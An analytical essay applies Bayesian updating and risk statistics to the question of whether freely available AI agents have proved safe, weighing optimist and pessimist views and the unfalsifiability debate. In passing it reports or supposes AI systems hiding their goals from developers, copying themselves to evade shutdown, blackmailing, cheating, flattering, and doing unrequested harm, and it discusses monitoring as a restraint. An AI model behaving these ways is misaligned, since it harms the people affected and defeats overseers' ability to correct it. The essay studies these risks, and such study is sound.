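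### The odds calculation

An observation supports one view over another only if that view made it more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if optimists are right ÷ chance of the observation if pessimists are right)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

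Each view must be one a person could have held in early 2023. "There was no catastrophe because the agents were too weak" doesn't qualify, because it assumes the outcome. In this calculation, an optimist thinks freely available agents will not cause a catastrophe even as they improve. A pessimist thinks they will once they are capable enough, but doesn't know when that will be. The percentages given for both are all illustrative.

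Suppose the optimist thought there was a 99.9% chance that 2023 and 2024 would pass without catastrophe, and the pessimist thought there was a 99% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01. Someone who initially gave each an even chance of being right should now think the optimist 50.2% likely to be right. It would take about 77 such two-year periods to move the odds from even to two to one in the optimist's favor.

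We would have learned far more from a catastrophe in those years than we did from its absence. The pessimist gave it a 1% chance and the optimist 0.1%, so a catastrophe would have left the undecided person about 91% confident that the pessimist was right. When both sides think an event unlikely, its absence can only be weak evidence, though its occurrence can be strong evidence. Still, a pessimist who would have treated a catastrophe as confirmation has to accept each year without one as slight evidence against their view.

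Suppose that for 2025 and 2026 the optimist put the chance of no catastrophe at 99.5%, and the pessimist, expecting more capable agents, put it at 90%. Two years without a catastrophe would then be 1.11 times as likely on the optimist's view as on the pessimist's, and someone undecided between the two would become 53% confident that the optimist is right. If the pessimist had put the chance at 50%, the ratio would be about 2 and the undecided person would reach 67%.

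Agents also began to do harm that nobody had asked for, such as cancelling a stranger's gym booking. Suppose the pessimist had given a rise in such acts an 80% chance and the optimist 40%. The ratio of the optimist's chance to the pessimist's is 0.5, which lowers the undecided person's probability that the optimist is right from 53% to 36%. But recorded incidents may have risen largely because more people used agents and posted about them. An optimist who foresaw that might have given the rise a 70% chance, and then the undecided person's probability falls only to 49%.

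| Pessimist's chance of a quiet 2025 and 2026 | Confidence in the optimist after the quiet alone | After a rise in unrequested harm that the optimist thought 40% likely | After a rise that the optimist thought 70% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 51% | 34% | 47% |
| 90% | 53% | 36% | 49% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 64% |

An undecided person can therefore reach an estimate anywhere between 34% and 67% from the same record without using an absurd figure. The arithmetic is also easy to misuse, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if each new probability takes the earlier observations into account. A surge in incidents and the press coverage of that surge, for example, can't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

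Hindsight is a bigger problem, because pessimists may be tempted to say now that they always expected quiet. Some people did expect early trouble, such as the forum participant who warned of havoc from AIs with free access to the web. If someone with that view had given a quiet 2023 and 2024 only a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio between an optimist's view and theirs would be about 5, and a person who had been undecided between the two should now be 83% confident in the optimist's.

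The calculation so far also leaves out the possibility that backups, monitoring and other remaining restraints kept harm low. Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone gives this explanation, the optimist's and the pessimist's a one-third chance each. Suppose also that the chance of two years without a catastrophe is 99.5% if the optimist is right, 98% if restraints are keeping harm low, and 90% if the pessimist is right. After two such years, the probabilities are about 35% for the optimist's explanation, 34% for restraints and 31% for the pessimist's. The absence of catastrophe is slight evidence against the pessimist, but it barely helps distinguish harmless agents from agents that other people's precautions kept in check.

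### What a clean record can rule out

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the risk of an event could be when it has never happened, without relying on what anyone expected. Suppose the event has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the risk is below about 1 in 500 with 95% confidence. This means that if the risk were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of the patients had the side effect.

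Suppose people have run 500,000 installations of freely available agents without a catastrophe. The rule puts the risk per installation below 6 in a million. If 50 million people then run agents at that risk, they should expect up to 300 catastrophes.

Nobody seriously expects 300 catastrophes. The limit is that high because this example assumes a hundred times as many future trials as past ones, and with no catastrophes so far, the limit is always three times that multiple. Counting tasks instead of installations doesn't lower it, because that increases both the past and future counts. The figure of 500,000 is also generous, close to the least believable count of OpenClaw installations on the open internet. With the better count of 63,070, the limit rises to 48 in a million, or about 2,400 catastrophes. Neither count includes installations hidden from the internet, so the real total is unknown.

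These limits might still seem useful as a worst case. They aren't, because free agents break both of the rule's assumptions.

The risk keeps changing because owners keep switching to better models. If only 50,000 of the 500,000 installations had used a model as able as today's best, the upper limit on the risk from today's agents would be 60 in a million. There have been no trials of next year's models. The risk could also have fallen, for instance as hosting companies added delays before deletions, and the rule would not account for that either.

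The installations are also not independent. Thousands of them may call the same model and so share any dangerous fault it has, even one that appears only in rare circumstances. An attacker who discovers a phrase that takes over one agent can try it on the rest. For failures like these, the number of trials is closer to the number of different models. If there have been 30, the limit is about 10% for each new one, which is too high to be reassuring.

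### Extreme losses and missing witnesses

Even a perfect count of accidents could mislead if most of the expected damage comes from very rare ones. A one in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion loss costs $1 billion a year on average. There is a 99.97% chance that three years would pass without such a loss, and an insurer who set prices by averaging those years would then charge nothing for this risk.

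Medium-sized losses can partly make up for this. Suppose 1,000 accidents each cost at least $1,000, and a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer. Only one accident in 10,000 should then cost over $10 million, and one in a million over $1 billion, so the 1,000 would probably include neither. If a loss ten times larger is instead only about three times rarer, about ten of the 1,000 should cost over $10 million and about one over $1 billion. This more dangerous pattern has a 37% chance of producing no billion-dollar loss, but it would almost certainly produce some losses over $10 million, so finding none of those would almost rule it out.

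Few agent accidents of that size are known, which is evidence against the more dangerous pattern for accidents that come in all sizes, such as deletions and outages. It is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that needs an ability no agent has yet had, because the record would not contain smaller versions of such an event.

Extinction is harder to reason about, because nobody would survive to record it. Whatever the risk was, anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far. On one view, the likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and survival is no evidence about the risk. The usual reply is that survival can still be evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had hit him. The dispute matters little for the record of freely available agents,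 because a loss of billions of dollars or a few thousand deaths would leave plenty of witnesses. The absence of those events is therefore ordinary evidence.

### Can the pessimists' theory fail a test?

The calculation can't count against a pessimist who never attaches a probability to any year. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a similar charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the book's theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should predict something about systems that already exist, so testing it shouldn't require a hostile superintelligence. If the theory predicts only what future superintelligences will do, they argue, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

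Millions of people use AI every day, often with new tools attached, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch it doing so. They compare suspecting AI of hidden motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning a mass poisoning. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

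In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line forum reply, S.K. answers that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so one that tried would gain nothing. If that is right, a hostile model and a friendly one would both have behaved well so far, and the likelihood ratio for that good behaviour is close to 1. The reply works for now, but once evaluators find that a model could survive on its own, its good behaviour will start to count as evidence.

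Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of charge with a parable in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). The spokesman for an investment fund boasts that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it. His opponent points out that an honest fund would pay them, but so would a fraud trying to attract more money, so investors have to use what else they know about funds. The spokesman then complains that the fraud theory is unfalsifiable because it doesn't predict when the fund will collapse. The opponent replies that a single toss can refute the belief that a coin always lands heads but not the belief that it is fair, and that this is no reason to assume every coin is biased.

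One reviewer of the essay could find nobody in 2024 who argued as crudely as the spokesman. The point about coins is still sound, and it shows how a theory can become less likely without any single observation refuting it. Ten heads in a row would favour the biased coin by 1,024 to one. The opponent in the parable also considers a 50% chance that the fund will collapse within two years. If an honest fund would never collapse, every further two years of payments doubles the odds that this one is honest. Pessimists about AI can be tested in the same way if they give a probability of catastrophe for each year or each level of ability.

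Some of Yudkowsky's argument is harder to test. In the fourth of his five stages of AI, systems are smart enough to hide their goals and show developers what the developers want to see. Optimists and pessimists would both expect good behaviour at that stage, so no amount of it would show who was right. Researchers would need other evidence, such as a reliable reading of a model's goals from its internal workings.

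Much of the dispute is over whether there is a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI too strong to stop. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect one. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and correct problems. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to explain why they expect a break. He suggests they may be thinking of how far human intelligence surpassed that of chimpanzees once our brains had grown several times larger.

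The absence of medium-sized disasters is evidence against the pessimists if AI becomes dangerous gradually, but almost no evidence if it does so abruptly. Pessimists can't assume an abrupt change just because it would reconcile their theory with the record. They need separate reasons to expect one, and an analogy with chimpanzees is a weak reason. Still, Kraus writes that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

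### What would have counted against the optimists?

A catastrophe would have counted against the optimists' view, but pessimists can likewise say that the lack of one would count against theirs. It is harder to name a smaller event that would have counted against the optimists' view while there was still time to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a partial answer in 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their thesis is that society absorbs AI slowly however fast the technology improves, so a new ability by itself doesn't test it. They wrote that neither a breakthrough announced the next day nor a disappointing new model should change anyone's confidence in their view. They accepted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that build better ones in turn. Asked about 2027, they made a real but vague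 forecast that it would look pretty much like 2025.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has narrowly held. Ben Wilson reported in December 2026, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots had statistically tied, after humans led by a wide margin the year before. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, though it is debatable whether giving to charity is against the donor's interests. Neither result bears directly on whether agents need boxing, but an optimist whose checkable predictions come this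 close to failing should be less sure of the others.

Kapoor and Narayanan later admitted to overestimating companies' precautions, so events can change their minds. Barnett and colleagues' view is harder to disprove. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI blackmail, cheating and flattery as signs of alien motives, and Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are human behaviours. But people have committed almost every kind of harm an agent could commit, so nearly any harm could fit a theory of "human drives". S.K. adds that human motives are not reassuring either, since ordinary Germans came to support the Nazis.

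### Observations that would tell the readings apart

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such observations in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, to discuss for eight weeks the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. To reach the worried group's final estimate, the sceptics would need evidence about 208 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one.

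The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would persuade them, and the worried group would be reassured if years passed without one. The Forecasting Research Institute still expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many ordinary abilities were even less useful.

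That result is discouraging, but the participants were forecasting existential catastrophe by the end of the century. The question of why freely available agents have done so little harm since 2023 is narrower, and observations over the next few years could resolve more of it.

| Observation | If optimists are right | If pessimists are right | If other restraints kept harm low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
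| A better model replaces a worse one, with the same permissions and monitoring | The worst incidents get no worse | The worst incidents get worse | Little change while the restraints hold |
| Similar users run the same model with and without a provider's monitoring | Little difference in harm | Little difference until the model is able enough | Clearly more harm without monitoring |
| A model as able as today's best company models becomes free to download | No jump in serious harm | A jump if the model is past the dangerous level | A jump, although the best models are no abler |
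| Evaluators confirm that agents can copy themselves and avoid shutdown | Agents rarely do it outside tests | Lasting escapes follow | Escapes last only where nobody is watching |
| A company corrects the behaviour behind a break-in | The correction carries over to later models | Later, abler models find ways round it | Outside limits matter more than the correction |

Confirming that agents have dangerous abilities would also make each later year without a catastrophe more informative. Suppose evaluators announce that freely available agents can now do serious damage, and the pessimist gives each following year a 50% chance of passing without a catastrophe while the optimist gives it 99%. Three such years would then favour the optimist by almost eight to one, which is far stronger evidence than everything since 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to provide evaluations of this kind by turning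 their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on standard tasks, into a warning system that detects when agents become able to transform particular fields. They say that agents reaching such levels would test their theory much more severely.

Investigators could start with the easier task of recording what ended each serious incident. In the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack, the agent ruined the extortion by failing to save the key, which is what pessimists mean by weakness. At Hugging Face, security staff detected the agents and stopped them. The gym agent removed one person from the waiting list and then stopped by itself, although it could apparently have removed more. Three cases are too few to show which ending is most common, but the Loss of Control Observatory already has more than 1,600 incidents that researchers could sort this way.
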